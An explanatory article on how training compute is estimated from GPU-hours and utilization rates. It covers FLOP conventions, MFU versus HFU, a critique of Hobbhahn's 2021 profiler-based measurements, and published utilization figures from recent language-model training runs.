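# Measuring FLOP/s empirically and GPU utilization assumptions in AI compute estimates

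## What is GPU utilization, and why do compute estimates need it?

Researchers who follow AI progress compare models, including models from different years, by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. Developers often leave this number out of their papers and instead report the hardware and how long the training took, commonly in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU (graphics processing unit, the kind of chip on which most AI training runs) in use for one hour. To estimate training compute, a forecaster multiplies the GPU time by the chip's top speed, which the manufacturer publishes, and then by the utilization rate, the share of that speed the run achieved, because no real training run sustains the top speed.

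### Operations and peak speeds

Training compute is measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers stored with a fractional part. FLOP/s means FLOP per second, which measures speed. Many authors write "FLOPs" for FLOP and "FLOPS" for FLOP/s, and the two are easy to confuse. A chip's peak FLOP/s is its highest theoretical speed.

Such a peak can be calculated from the hardware specifications of NVIDIA's H100, a widely used data-center GPU. The chip has 132 processor blocks, each with four matrix-multiplication circuits called Tensor Cores. According to Lockwood, in *peak FLOPS*, each Tensor Core completes 512 fused multiply-adds (FMAs) per clock cycle. An FMA is a multiplication and an addition carried out as one instruction, which the datasheet arithmetic counts as two FLOP. The chip therefore does 132 × 4 × 1,024 FLOP per cycle. At 1.83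 billion cycles per second, that is 989 trillion FLOP/s, or 989 TFLOP/s. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, by Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026), derives the same figure.

Some profilers, which are programs that record what another program does while it runs, count an FMA as one operation instead of two. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of the training compute of notable models, counts it as two in *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* because chip makers do. Combining an operation count from one convention with a peak FLOP/s figure from the other introduces a factor-of-two error.

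The peak also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits represent each number. The 989 TFLOP/s figure is for BF16, a 16-bit format common in training. The peak doubles to about 1,979 TFLOP/s in the 8-bit format FP8 and falls to 67 TFLOP/s in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic (FP32) outside the Tensor Cores.

NVIDIA's H100 product table lists 1,979 TFLOP/s for BF16 and 3,958 for FP8, each with an asterisk. According to the University of Tübingen's *H100* page, written for users of its computing cluster, the asterisk means that the figures assume sparsity and halve without it. Sparsity is a feature that lets the chip skip weights that are zero in a fixed pattern. As Lockwood points out, the GPU does not do twice as much arithmetic with it. Epoch AI regards the feature as relevant only for running finished models, so the right figure for training is the "dense" one. Because 1,979 is both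 the sparse peak for BF16 and the dense peak for FP8, a reader who sees it without a label can't tell which is meant.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method, operation counting, needs no hardware data. It counts the arithmetic a network does for each training example. In the forward pass, the example goes through the network's layers to produce a prediction. In the backward pass, the program uses the prediction's error to calculate how each weight (an adjustable number in the network, also called a parameter) should change. Nearly all the arithmetic in both passes is matrix multiplication, so one layer is enough to show how to count the operations.

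Let N tokens, which are words or pieces of words, enter a layer as a matrix A with N rows and P columns. The layer's weights form a matrix B with P rows and M columns, and the output is C = AB. Every token meets every weight once, and each meeting costs a multiplication and an addition, so the forward pass takes 2NPM FLOP. The backward pass starts from the gradient of the error L with respect to C and needs two products:

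- ∂L/∂B = Aᵀ(∂L/∂C), which shows how to change this layer's weights;
- ∂L/∂A = (∂L/∂C)Bᵀ, which the layer before needs for its own backward pass.

Both products involve the same three dimensions, so each costs 2NPM again. The backward pass therefore takes 4NPM, twice the forward pass, and the two together take 6NPM. This is the derivation in How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online textbook. Since PM is simply the number of weights, the total is 6 FLOP per weight per token. Two formulas follow, the first for networks in general and the second for language models in which every token uses every parameter ("dense" models):

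training compute ≈ 3 × FLOP in one forward pass × examples × epochs

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

An epoch is one pass through the whole training set, and the second formula counts a token each time the model trains on it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the factor of 6 early on, and papers such as *CWM* (2025), on a model for writing code, still derive it the same way.

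For deep networks trained with large batches, 2:1 is a good approximation of the ratio of backward-pass to forward-pass FLOP, but Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla found for Epoch AI that the ratio can range from 1:1 to 3:1. It is 1:1 in the first layer, because no earlier layer needs a gradient from it. It can approach 3:1 in a network trained on tiny batches, because updating the weights takes additional compute, about 18 FLOP per parameter with the Adam optimizer. The update happens only once per batch, so with a million tokens in the batch it adds 18 FLOP per parameter to the roughly 6 million used by the forward and backward passes.

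The formula needs two further corrections for language models. The first is for attention, the mechanism by which a token draws on the other tokens in the text. Part of its computation doesn't involve weights and grows with the length of the text, so the factor of 6 doesn't cover it. How To Scale Your Model puts this part at T/(8D) of the rest of the computation, where T is the text length in tokens and D is the width of the model. For a width of 8,192, that is about 6 percent at 4,096 tokens and reaches 100 percent only at around 65,000. The second is for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so the formula should count only these active parameters.

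The second method, the GPU-time method, needs to know nothing about the network:

training compute = training time × number of chips × peak FLOP/s × utilization rate

Training a hypothetical dense model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP by operation counting. An H100 running at its BF16 peak does 3.56 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so the training would need about 16,900 GPU-hours at that speed. If the developer reports using 42,000 GPU-hours, the utilization rate was 0.40. If the developer reports only the GPU-hours, a forecaster has to assume a utilization rate, and the compute estimate is proportional to it. Assuming 0.3 gives 4.5 × 10²² FLOP, while assuming 0.5 gives 7.5 × 10²².

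This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations where it can, as it explains in *Estimation*, the methods page of its database. Often it can't, because the architecture is too complicated or the developer left out the details. For an image model called Image GPT, OpenAI gave only "roughly 2500 V100-days", the V100 being an older NVIDIA chip. Epoch AI assumed 16-bit arithmetic, for which the V100's peak is 125 TFLOP/s, and a utilization of 30 percent, and got 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. On the few models for which it could apply both methods, the results differed by a factor of 1.7 at most, which is somewhat reassuring. Chip counts, training times and peaks can be looked up if someone has published them, but utilization first has to be measured. Hobbhahn tried to do this for Epoch AI in 2021 and got results between 0.3 and 0.75 for most networks.

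### Why chips fall short of their peak

The first obstacle is memory. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can multiply them, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists a maximum of 3.35 trillion bytes per second between the H100's memory and its processors. To reach 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chip therefore has to perform about 295 operations for every byte it moves. Otherwise, its arithmetic units sit idle. Large matrix multiplications easily exceed this ratio. Multiplying two square BF16 matrices with n rows takes 2n³ FLOP and moves at least 6n² bytes (two matrices in, one out, two bytes per number), or up to n/3 operations per byte. That is over 1,300 at n = 4,096, but below roughly n = 900 the multiplication is too small to keep the chip busy. Simple steps such as adding two lists of numbers fall far short of it, with one operation for every six bytes. Pedersen and colleagues cite a count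 in which matrix multiplication makes up 99.8 percent of the FLOP in a transformer layer, the building block of current language models. The other 0.2 percent takes much more than 0.2 percent of the time.

Small batches lower utilization further. A layer has to load its weights however many tokens it processes, so with fewer tokens the GPU does less computation for each weight it loads. The step that updates the weights also moves the same amount of data whatever the batch size. In *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation*, Enskat and Wiesner (2026) trained three families of language models on six kinds of GPU, one GPU at a time, with batches of 1 to 128 texts. The GPUs reached around 1 percent of their peak at a batch size of 1 and 28 to 44 percent at a batch size of 128.

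Large models need many chips, and the chips have to exchange results. An H100 sends data to its neighbors in the same server at 450 billion bytes per second, about a seventh of its memory bandwidth. Links between servers are usually slower still. On the American supercomputer Perlmutter, used for the tests in *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh and colleagues, 2026), links within a server are twelve times as fast as links between servers. *Transformative AI and Compute* therefore warns that ten GPUs with 10 TFLOP/s each do not add up to 100 TFLOP/s. The loss can be modest, though. In *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022), going from 280 to 2,240 GPUs on a model with 530 billion parameters lowered utilization only from 56.0 to 54.2 percent.

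Power is a less obvious limit. The H100's datasheet peak is based on a clock speed of 1,830 million cycles per second, but the chip slows its clock when it draws too much power or gets too hot. During one long matrix multiplication, Pedersen and colleagues recorded an average of 1,352 million cycles per second. At that speed, even a program that wasted no cycles would have reached only 74 percent of that peak.

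Chips also spend time doing no useful arithmetic because of software or breakdowns. Ding and colleagues compared training programs on identical hardware and found that one program at its best settings could be up to three times slower than another at its best settings. Pedersen and colleagues describe a run on 256 H100s in which someone had left a debugging option on. The GPUs spent most of each step waiting for checking messages to circulate, and utilization rose 2.5-fold once the team removed the option. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a utilization of 21 percent for steady training and 18 percent including the slow warm-up after each restart. An estimator needs to know whether a published rate includes such losses, since reported GPU-hours may well include them.

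### Three figures called utilization

So far "utilization" has meant operations per second divided by peak operations per second, without specifying which operations count. Korthikanti and colleagues distinguish two measures. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that one forward and one backward pass mathematically require, however the program carries them out. Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) counts every operation the chip performs, including repeats.

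Repeated computation is common because the backward pass needs the forward pass's intermediate results, called activations, which take up a lot of memory. How To Scale Your Model estimates that they require 84 terabytes for a model with 64 layers and a width of 8,192, trained on 4 million tokens at a time. That is more than the combined memory of a thousand H100s. Developers therefore often discard most activations and recompute them when the backward pass needs them.

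If a forward pass takes 1 unit of work, the backward pass takes 2, so a training step requires 3. If the program recomputes all activations, it runs the forward pass a second time and the chip performs 4 units. If the chip could have performed 10 units at its peak in the time the step took, model FLOP/s utilization (MFU) is 3/10, or 30 percent, and hardware FLOP/s utilization (HFU) is 4/10, or 40 percent. HFU is a third higher because it includes the recomputation, which doesn't train the model any further.

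Pedersen and colleagues found this discrepancy in a video-generation model running on 256 GPUs. The training software reported 26 percent utilization, while the chips' built-in counters indicated 34 percent. The software had left out recomputation, and including it raised the reported figure to 33 percent. They present this as correcting an error in the software's MFU, but under Korthikanti and colleagues' definitions, 26 percent was the correct MFU and 33 percent is the HFU. The gap can be much smaller, as it was when Korthikanti and colleagues recomputed only the activations that take up a lot of memory but need little compute to produce. For a model with a trillion parameters, they got an MFU of 56.3 percent and an HFU of 57.0 percent.

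When training compute is estimated from GPU time, using MFU gives a result consistent with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens. Using HFU instead gives the number of operations the chips executed, which can be up to a third higher for the same run.

The peak in the denominator has to match as well. In a run on 6,144 GPUs that Pedersen and colleagues followed, the operators temporarily switched from mixed number formats to BF16 alone. The chips did about as many operations per second as before, but MFU went up because the peak for BF16 is lower. A careful report therefore gives its conventions along with its rate, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* does: 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, no recomputation, and the dense BF16 peak as the denominator.

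The third figure is the "GPU utilization" shown by monitoring tools such as NVIDIA's nvidia-smi, which is the share of time in which the GPU was running any program, however slowly. In tests by Enskat and Wiesner, it was 40 to 55 percent on NVIDIA chips at a batch size of 1, when MFU was around 1 percent, and it approached 90 percent well before MFU leveled off. On the one AMD chip they tested, it was 100 percent at every batch size. A developer that reports 90 percent GPU utilization probably means this figure. Using 0.9 in the GPU-time method would overstate the compute of even the large-batch runs in these tests two- to threefold.

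## What did Hobbhahn measure in 2021, and does the result hold?

Hobbhahn ran the experiment for "Parameter, Compute and Data Trends in Machine Learning", a project that needed utilization rates for different networks and GPUs to estimate training compute. Counting the operations was the hard part. Hobbhahn had never estimated FLOP before and warned readers that the post might contain "rookie mistakes".

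### Thirteen networks on one GPU

Hobbhahn tested 13 standard image classifiers: five ResNets, four VGG networks, a Wide ResNet, AlexNet, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0. All ran on a Tesla P100, an older NVIDIA GPU that seemed to be the default in Colab, Google's online notebook service. Each input had 224 × 224 pixels and three color channels, and the networks sorted the inputs into ten classes. Some tests used single batches of random numbers, and others used the 10,000 test images of CIFAR10, a common set of small photographs. Hobbhahn ran some networks with several batch sizes.

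Hobbhahn counted the operations in the forward pass with three software packages (fvcore, ptflops and pthflops) and with the profiler built into PyTorch, the software library that ran the networks. All four gave very similar counts, but none covers the backward pass, which accounts for about two-thirds of the arithmetic in training. To count the backward pass, Hobbhahn combined the PyTorch profiler with NVIDIA's Nsight Systems and called the combination "profiler_nvtx". Another NVIDIA tool, DLProf, wouldn't install in Colab and gave no operation counts on a different computer.

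### How the profiler miscounted

For a single image, profiler_nvtx sometimes reported far fewer forward-pass operations than the other four counters. Batches of 64 and 128 images should also take 64 and 128 times as many operations as one image, but for some networks profiler_nvtx's counts didn't grow in proportion, in either the forward or the backward pass.

Hobbhahn then compared the counts operation by operation, for example in AlexNet. Many of profiler_nvtx's counts were exactly twice fvcore's, which is correct because profiler_nvtx counts an FMA as two operations and fvcore counts it as one. But the profiler also missed some operations, recording zero FLOP for them, and recorded others several times. In the worst case, it recorded one operation in VGG13's forward pass 16 times.

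In a follow-up post, Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla name the profiler as PyProf, an NVIDIA tool. Errors of both kinds are unsurprising, since PyProf calculates the number of operations instead of measuring it. According to *PyProf* (Agrawal and Kolodziej, 2020), the tool identifies the PyTorch operation that launched each kernel (a small program that runs on the GPU), then calculates the FLOP from the type of operation and the size of its inputs. NVIDIA's published code assigns a count of zero to operations of unsupported types. A comment in the code describes the way PyProf identifies operations as "a heuristic and not a foolproof method".

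Judging from PyProf's code, the repeated counts may come from operations that launch several kernels. For batch normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs, the code assigns the full FLOP count to every kernel. If it treats convolutions the same way, the FLOP of a convolution that launches 16 kernels would be counted 16 times. Hobbhahn found no reason for the repeats.

Hobbhahn deleted the repeated entries, which made the counts somewhat more consistent across batch sizes. He could not recover the missed operations, so the counts are still too low for some networks. NVIDIA stopped contributing to PyProf at the end of June 2021. When a reader later asked whether the profilers had become more precise, Hobbhahn replied that he had not tested them since and didn't know how later attempts to improve them had gone.

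### The utilization rates

Hobbhahn calculated the utilization rate in four ways, which differ in where the number of operations comes from:

- "theory" takes fvcore's count for the forward pass and multiplies it by three to include the backward pass;
- "one" takes the profiler's count for training on a single image;
- "batch" takes the profiler's count for one batch;
- "epoch" takes the profiler's count for one epoch.

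Most of the realistic rates were between 0.3 and 0.75. The theory rates were often close to the batch and epoch rates. Training on a single image was much less efficient, as Hobbhahn had expected. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 were the exceptions, with rates around 0.04 and low values in all four calculations.

The agreement between theory and profiler supports the operation counts but can't confirm the rates. All four calculations use GPU time and the same peak, so a mistake in either could shift all four results together. The counts aren't fully independent either, since PyProf calculates them from the sizes of the layers' inputs instead of measuring the chip's arithmetic.

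The factor of three in the theory method assumes that the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. After the cleaning, the profiler's counts mostly agreed. The ratio of backward to forward operations was 2:1 for convolutions and fully connected layers, which account for nearly all the computation, and 1:1 for minor operations such as pooling. In the follow-up post, Hobbhahn and Sevilla tested their derived range of 1:1 to 3:1 on small networks. The ratio fell toward 1:1 with larger batches in a network with nearly all its weights in the first layer, and came close to 3:1 with tiny batches in a network with a single input and almost all its weights in later layers. In a convolutional network, batch size had no visible effect, and adding layers raised the ratio toward 2:1. They used the same flawed profiler, with corrections, but the results match the equations. For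 deep image classifiers, the factor of three is probably the most reliable number in the calculation.

Batch size had less effect than Hobbhahn expected. Larger batches shortened training only minimally in four of five networks and not at all in VGG13, possibly because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in every image, so even a modest batch keeps the GPU busy. Hobbhahn also suggested that the timings, which measured GPU time rather than wall-clock time, may have hidden some of the overhead that larger batches reduce.

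If Hobbhahn's rates are based on GPU time alone, they leave out waiting time that reported GPU-hours may include. For example, a GPU that achieves 0.5 of its peak while working but waits for a fifth of each hour has a utilization of 0.4 over the whole hour. Rates that leave out waiting time are therefore likely to be too high for the GPU-time method, though Hobbhahn's experiment doesn't show by how much.

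### Are the MobileNet and EfficientNet rates real?

Hobbhahn assumed that the two rates around 0.04 were errors and that the profiler had miscounted the operations in "inverted bottlenecks", a type of block that both networks use. The profiler did have trouble with these networks, since their backward-forward ratios were also far from 2:1. But a profiler miscount can't explain why the theory method also gave low rates, because that method uses fvcore's operation count instead of the profiler's, and fvcore's count agreed with the other forward-pass counters.

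A better explanation is that these networks really do run slowly on GPUs, because they rely on depthwise convolutions. A convolution's input has many channels, each a grid of numbers. An ordinary convolution combines all the channels to produce each output value, while a depthwise convolution filters each channel separately. This cuts the arithmetic by a factor equal to the number of channels, but the chip still reads and writes nearly as much data.

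The formulas in *Run, Don't Walk* (Chen, Kao and colleagues, 2023) imply that, for 96 channels of 56 × 56 values, an ordinary convolution with 3 × 3 filters performs about 380 FMAs for every number it moves to or from memory, compared with about 4.5 for a depthwise convolution. At that ratio, a depthwise convolution leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time. Inverted bottlenecks add to the memory traffic because they increase the number of channels before the depthwise step, sixfold in MobileNetV2. *Fusing Depthwise and Pointwise Convolutions for Efficient Inference on GPUs* (2024) also describes depthwise convolutions as limited by memory more often than ordinary ones.

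Chen and colleagues also measured speeds on an NVIDIA 2080 Ti, where ordinary convolutions averaged 10,151 billion FMAs per second and depthwise ones 313 billion, a 32-fold difference. The gap between whole networks is smaller, because a network like MobileNetV2 also contains other layers. Multiplying Chen and colleagues' operation counts by the images processed per second gives about 1.3 trillion FMAs per second for MobileNetV2 and 3.9 trillion for ResNet50. If MobileNetV2 had also run at a third of the usual rate in Hobbhahn's tests, its utilization would have been between 0.1 and 0.25, which is low but still well above 0.04.

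These speeds are for running trained networks, though, and depthwise convolutions run less efficiently during training. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Diagonalwise Refactorization*, trained the original MobileNet on a GTX 1080 Ti, a GPU of the same generation as the P100. In Caffe, an older software library, the depthwise layers accounted for 3 percent of the operations but 83 percent of the training time. In one of these layers, the backward pass took 195 milliseconds and the forward pass 20, about ten times as long for twice as many operations.

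Qin and colleagues' figures imply that MobileNet as a whole ran at about a sixth of the rate of its 1 × 1 convolutions, which accounted for 95 percent of the arithmetic. If those convolutions had run at 30 percent of the chip's peak, the whole network would have run at about 5 percent.

PyTorch was faster than Caffe but had the same problem. It took 812 milliseconds for a batch of 64 images with depthwise convolutions and only 244 with ordinary ones, even though ordinary convolutions require far more arithmetic. The software was several years older than Hobbhahn's, and later versions may well have handled depthwise convolutions better, so the measurements don't confirm the figure of 0.04. But they make it likely that the true rates were very low and that Hobbhahn was wrong to attribute them to the profiler.

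Applying the 0.3–0.75 range to an unfamiliar network can overstate its training compute. If the network ran at a utilization of 0.04, assuming 0.3 would make the estimate 7.5 times too high.

### Did the runs use half precision?

The second problem could affect all 13 networks. Hobbhahn halved the profiler's counts to match fvcore, which counts each FMA as one operation. But NVIDIA counts each FMA as two in its peak FLOP/s figures, and on its own this mismatch would halve every utilization rate. The mistake is easy to make, and a commenter on *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a discussion of another counting tool, pointed out that the tool's results also needed doubling.

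Hobbhahn noticed the mismatch but argued that a second factor of two canceled it. PyTorch, he wrote, automatically converts 32-bit numbers (single precision, or FP32) to 16-bit numbers (half precision, or FP16) during training, and the P100 is twice as fast in half precision. The argument makes sense if he divided by the single-precision peak. Let M be the number of FMAs, t the GPU time and P the single-precision peak. The published rate is then M / (t × P), and the correct rate depends on the number format:

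half precision: 2M / (t × 2P) = M / (t × P)

single precision: 2M / (t × P)

In half precision the two factors cancel and the published rates are correct. In single precision every rate doubles:

| Format of the runs | Most networks | MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half precision (as published) | 0.3–0.75 | about 0.04 |
| Single precision | 0.6–1.5 | about 0.08 |

PyTorch doesn't make this conversion by itself. In announcing its "automatic mixed precision" feature, PyTorch (2020) explained that training uses FP32 by default and that the feature affects only the parts of a program where the user enables it. The current documentation also describes it as something the programmer has to add to the code. The feature is automatic only in that, once enabled, it chooses the format for each operation. The name may have misled Hobbhahn, who doesn't mention enabling it.

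He may still have used half precision in another way. NVIDIA's PyProf included an example script for profiling image classifiers. The script covers all of Hobbhahn's 13 networks except EfficientNet-B0, and it explicitly converts the network and the images to half precision. If Hobbhahn adapted that script, the published rates are correct, although not for the reason he gave. We can't tell from the post alone whether he did use half precision, but the profiler's output could show it, because PyProf lists the number format of each operation.

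The fastest runs look suspicious whether they used single or half precision. Their measured speed is 1.5 times the P100's single-precision peak, or 0.75 times its half-precision peak. No chip can exceed its peak, so if the runs used single precision, the figure can't be the speed at which the P100 did arithmetic. In half precision the speed is possible in theory, but PyTorch's guide to mixed precision describes only a "modest speedup" on GPUs of the P100's generation, compared with a factor of two to three on later chips with Tensor Cores.

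Fast convolution algorithms could account for such speeds. The usual operation counts assume that the chip computes a convolution directly, multiplying each weight by every input value it applies to. According to NVIDIA, its cuDNN library, which PyTorch can use for convolutions, also offers methods based on Winograd and Fourier transforms. These transform the data so that the same result takes fewer operations. For 3 × 3 filters, the Winograd method can reduce the arithmetic by a factor of 2.25. With that reduction, a chip that appeared to run at 1.5 times its peak would actually be running at about 0.67 times its peak.

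VGG networks would benefit most from fast convolution algorithms because all their convolutions use 3 × 3 filters. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B0 would gain little, because these algorithms reduce arithmetic, while depthwise convolutions are limited by memory bandwidth. Fast algorithms may have widened the gap between these two networks and the rest.

The other possible explanation is that the profiler missed the running time of some operations, as it missed their FLOP, which would make the total time too short and the rates too high. Hobbhahn didn't test either explanation, and the doubled range is an inference from PyTorch's documentation, not a new measurement. If the runs did use single precision, applying the published range of 0.3–0.75 to another single-precision run will give half the FLOP that the correctly converted measurements would give.

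## What utilization do real training runs reach?

Hobbhahn tested small image classifiers on one GPU, but forecasters mostly want to know about language models trained on hundreds or thousands of GPUs. Developers have published utilization rates for some of these. For large models up to 2024, the rates range from about 25 to 62 percent. Reports from 2026 give 21 percent for the pretraining of two mixture-of-experts models. For the larger of the two, that figure covers only steady training, and the rate is about 13 percent when restarts and idle time are included.

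### The record up to 2024

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has the lowest utilization in the early record, at 25 percent. GShard, a Google model, reached 39 percent. Epoch AI cites a 2021 paper by Patterson and colleagues for both figures. In 2021, researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft who were trying to maximize utilization reached 43 to 52 percent with Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's software for training large models across many GPUs. Google reported 56.5 percent for its dialogue model LaMDA. It trained LaMDA with GSPMD, a system for dividing a model among many chips, which has reportedly reached 62 percent. Epoch AI doesn't specify whether these rates include recomputed operations, so some may be HFU.

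According to Pedersen and colleagues, MFU became popular with Google's 2022 paper on its language model PaLM. The 54 to 56 percent that Korthikanti and colleagues measured that year was already an MFU figure. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites a reported MFU of 38 to 43 percent for Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that Meta trained on H100s and released in 2024.

### Recent jobs and runs

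Published rates tend to come from flagship runs that engineers spent months tuning. For more ordinary jobs, the best sample is Pedersen and colleagues' data on 608 training jobs that an NVIDIA research group ran on H100s in August and September 2025. The mean MFU was 25.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 10.9 points. Size alone doesn't explain the spread, since jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 35.0 percent, jobs on 1,536 GPUs 12.4 percent, and jobs on 5,888 GPUs 13.6 percent. The overall mean weights every job equally, regardless of size or duration, so it isn't an average over GPU-hours. In a separate two-week review of large internal clusters, MFU averaged about 20 percent, but only about a fifth of the workloads had MFU data.

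The *Beam Model Technical Report* is the most detailed account of a single large run. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model from the AI company Reflection. It has 501 billion parameters and uses 23.4 billion of them for each token. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs, mostly in BF16, and reports an MFU of 21 percent in steady training and 18 percent over all executed steps. In the next stage, in which the model learned to handle longer texts, the median MFU was 13.7 percent with texts of up to 32,000 tokens and 7.7 percent with texts of up to 512,000.

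*EngGPT2* (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for a much smaller Italian model with 3 billion active parameters. The model was trained on up to 512 A100s, the generation before the H100. MFU averaged 21 percent in pretraining and peaked at 31 percent. It fell to 14 percent with longer texts and 8 percent in a later stage on 64 GPUs. In post-training, which turns the model into a chat assistant, it stayed well below 10 percent because the GPUs spent time generating text and waiting for one another. These later stages hardly affect the total, since pretraining took about 235,000 of the roughly 250,000 GPU-hours.

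Mixture-of-experts models can do much better than this. DeepSeek-V3 reached 39 or 44 percent of the BF16 peak, depending on how one counts attention, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). Some small models also do well. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes a family of Romanian language models, in which those with 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters reached about 48 to 52 percent on four H100s. The 160-million-parameter model, which was too small to keep the GPUs busy, and the 6-billion-parameter model had much lower rates.

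| Run | Year of report | Utilization | What the rate represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2021 | 25% | Large dense model |
| Megatron-LM | 2021 | 43–52% | Large language models, tuned for high utilization |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 38–43% | Large dense model on H100s |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2025 | 39–44% | Large mixture-of-experts model, share of BF16 peak |
| 608 NVIDIA jobs | 2026 | 25.1% | Mean over research jobs on 8 to 5,888 GPUs |
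| EngGPT2 | 2026 | 21% | Small mixture-of-experts model, pretraining average |
| Beam, pretraining | 2026 | 21%; 18% | Steady training; all executed steps |
| Beam, longer texts | 2026 | 13.7%; 7.7% | Up to 32,000 tokens; up to 512,000 tokens |
| Neurograf v1 | 2026 | 48–52% | Models of 560 million to 3.2 billion parameters on four H100s |

All of these are language models, and their utilization rates don't apply to other kinds of network. *EvoSkillRec* (2026) reports an MFU of 1.43 percent for a model that ranks videos for recommendation. Such models consist mostly of large lookup tables, which take up memory but need little arithmetic.

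### What lowers the rate

Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) provide the cleanest evidence on mixture-of-experts models in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*. They trained small models with and without experts on H100s, matching the number of active parameters, the languages and the amount of training. Mean MFU fell from 35.7 percent for the dense models to 22.0 percent for models with 32 experts, which needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours. They attribute the drop to their own software, which they hadn't optimized for so many configurations, rather than to a limit of the mixture-of-experts design.

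Mixture-of-experts models take work to optimize, though. In a large model, the experts are on different GPUs, so each token's data has to be sent to its experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. On DeepSeek's H800s, a variant of the H100, moving this data occupied up to 20 of each GPU's processor blocks. An H100 has 132. The GPUs also have to wait for one another, because each group holds only some of the model's layers. This idle time took 2.1 of the 19.9 seconds in each DeepSeek-V3 training step.

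Such delays reduce utilization more on faster chips. The H800 has a BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s, and Reflection uses a peak of 2,250 for its GB300s, but both companies' clusters had a network speed of 400 gigabits per second per GPU. Reflection avoided some of these delays by keeping traffic between experts inside racks of 72 GPUs, where the links are far faster.

Good software can make up for the difference. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) reports a benchmark based on DeepSeek-V3 that ran at 368 TFLOP/s per GPU on H100s (37 percent of BF16 peak) and 1,048 on the newer GB200s (42 percent). The benchmark forced tokens to be spread evenly among the experts, which real training only approximates. An older chip also doesn't guarantee high utilization, since EngGPT2 reached only 21 percent.

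Part of the decline with long texts comes from how developers count operations. Reflection leaves out attention, which made up only about 2 percent of the operations in pretraining but takes a larger share as texts get longer. At 512,000 tokens, the chips therefore did a good deal of work that the 7.7 percent doesn't include. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) does count attention. For a model with 8 billion parameters and texts of 8,192 tokens, it counts 45.0 billion FLOP per token for the weights and another 12.9 billion for attention, so including attention raises the run's reported MFU by 29 percent.

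Restarts matter more than a rate for steady training suggests. Beam's pretraining lasted 21.9 days and recovered from interruptions 103 times. The median recovery took 9.7 minutes to reach the first new step and then another 34 minutes to get back to 90 percent of the usual speed. This slow warm-up accounts for the difference between 21 and 18 percent. (In its introduction, Reflection describes the 21 percent as accounting for restarts, but it lists the figure as a steady-state rate in its table of measurements.)

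The 18 percent utilization still doesn't account for time when no training step was running, or for steps lost when the run went back to an earlier checkpoint. Only 77.0 percent of the 21.9 days went into steps that contributed to the final model, although this rose to 92.3 percent for the last fifth of the steps, after Reflection had fixed several problems. Multiplying 18 percent by 77 percent gives a utilization of about 14 percent for the whole period.

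Operation counting gives a similar result. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and 6,144 GPUs provide 3.23 million GPU-hours in 21.9 days, which implies a utilization of 13 percent. A forecaster who knew only the GPU-hours and the 21 percent would estimate 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 1.6 times the figure from operation counting. Part of this error arises because the published hours include 1.7 days in which Reflection used the cluster for other purposes.

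### Working back from GPU-hours

The same check is possible for any model whose developer has published its size, training data and GPU-hours:

utilization rate = training compute / (GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s)

For Llama 3.1 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches 6 × 405 billion parameters × 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours on the model's information page. At the BF16 peak of 989 TFLOP/s:

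3.8 × 10²⁵ / (30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) = 0.346

The 34.6 percent rate is below the reported 38 to 43 percent, and attention may account for much of the gap. NVIDIA's benchmark instructions for this model give 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for one text, while the factor-of-6 formula gives 1.99 × 10¹⁶ for 8,192 tokens. NVIDIA's count is 9 percent higher, and using it would raise the rate to 37.7 percent. If Meta also counted attention in its MFU, the remaining gap corresponds to between 1 and 12 percent of the GPU-hours. Meta describes the hours as the total GPU time for training the model, so restarts or later training stages could easily account for the remaining gap.

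For DeepSeek-V3, the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.664 million H800-hours of pretraining. Operation counting gives 3.29 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek's own rates imply that the H800 has the same BF16 peak as the H100, so:

3.29 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) = 0.346

The match with Llama is a coincidence. Here, too, the result is below the developer's own figures of 38.9 and 43.7 percent, but lost time can't explain the gap. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that 2,048 GPUs processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that pace, 14.8 trillion tokens take 2.67 million GPU-hours, which is almost exactly the published number, so that number seems to include no downtime.

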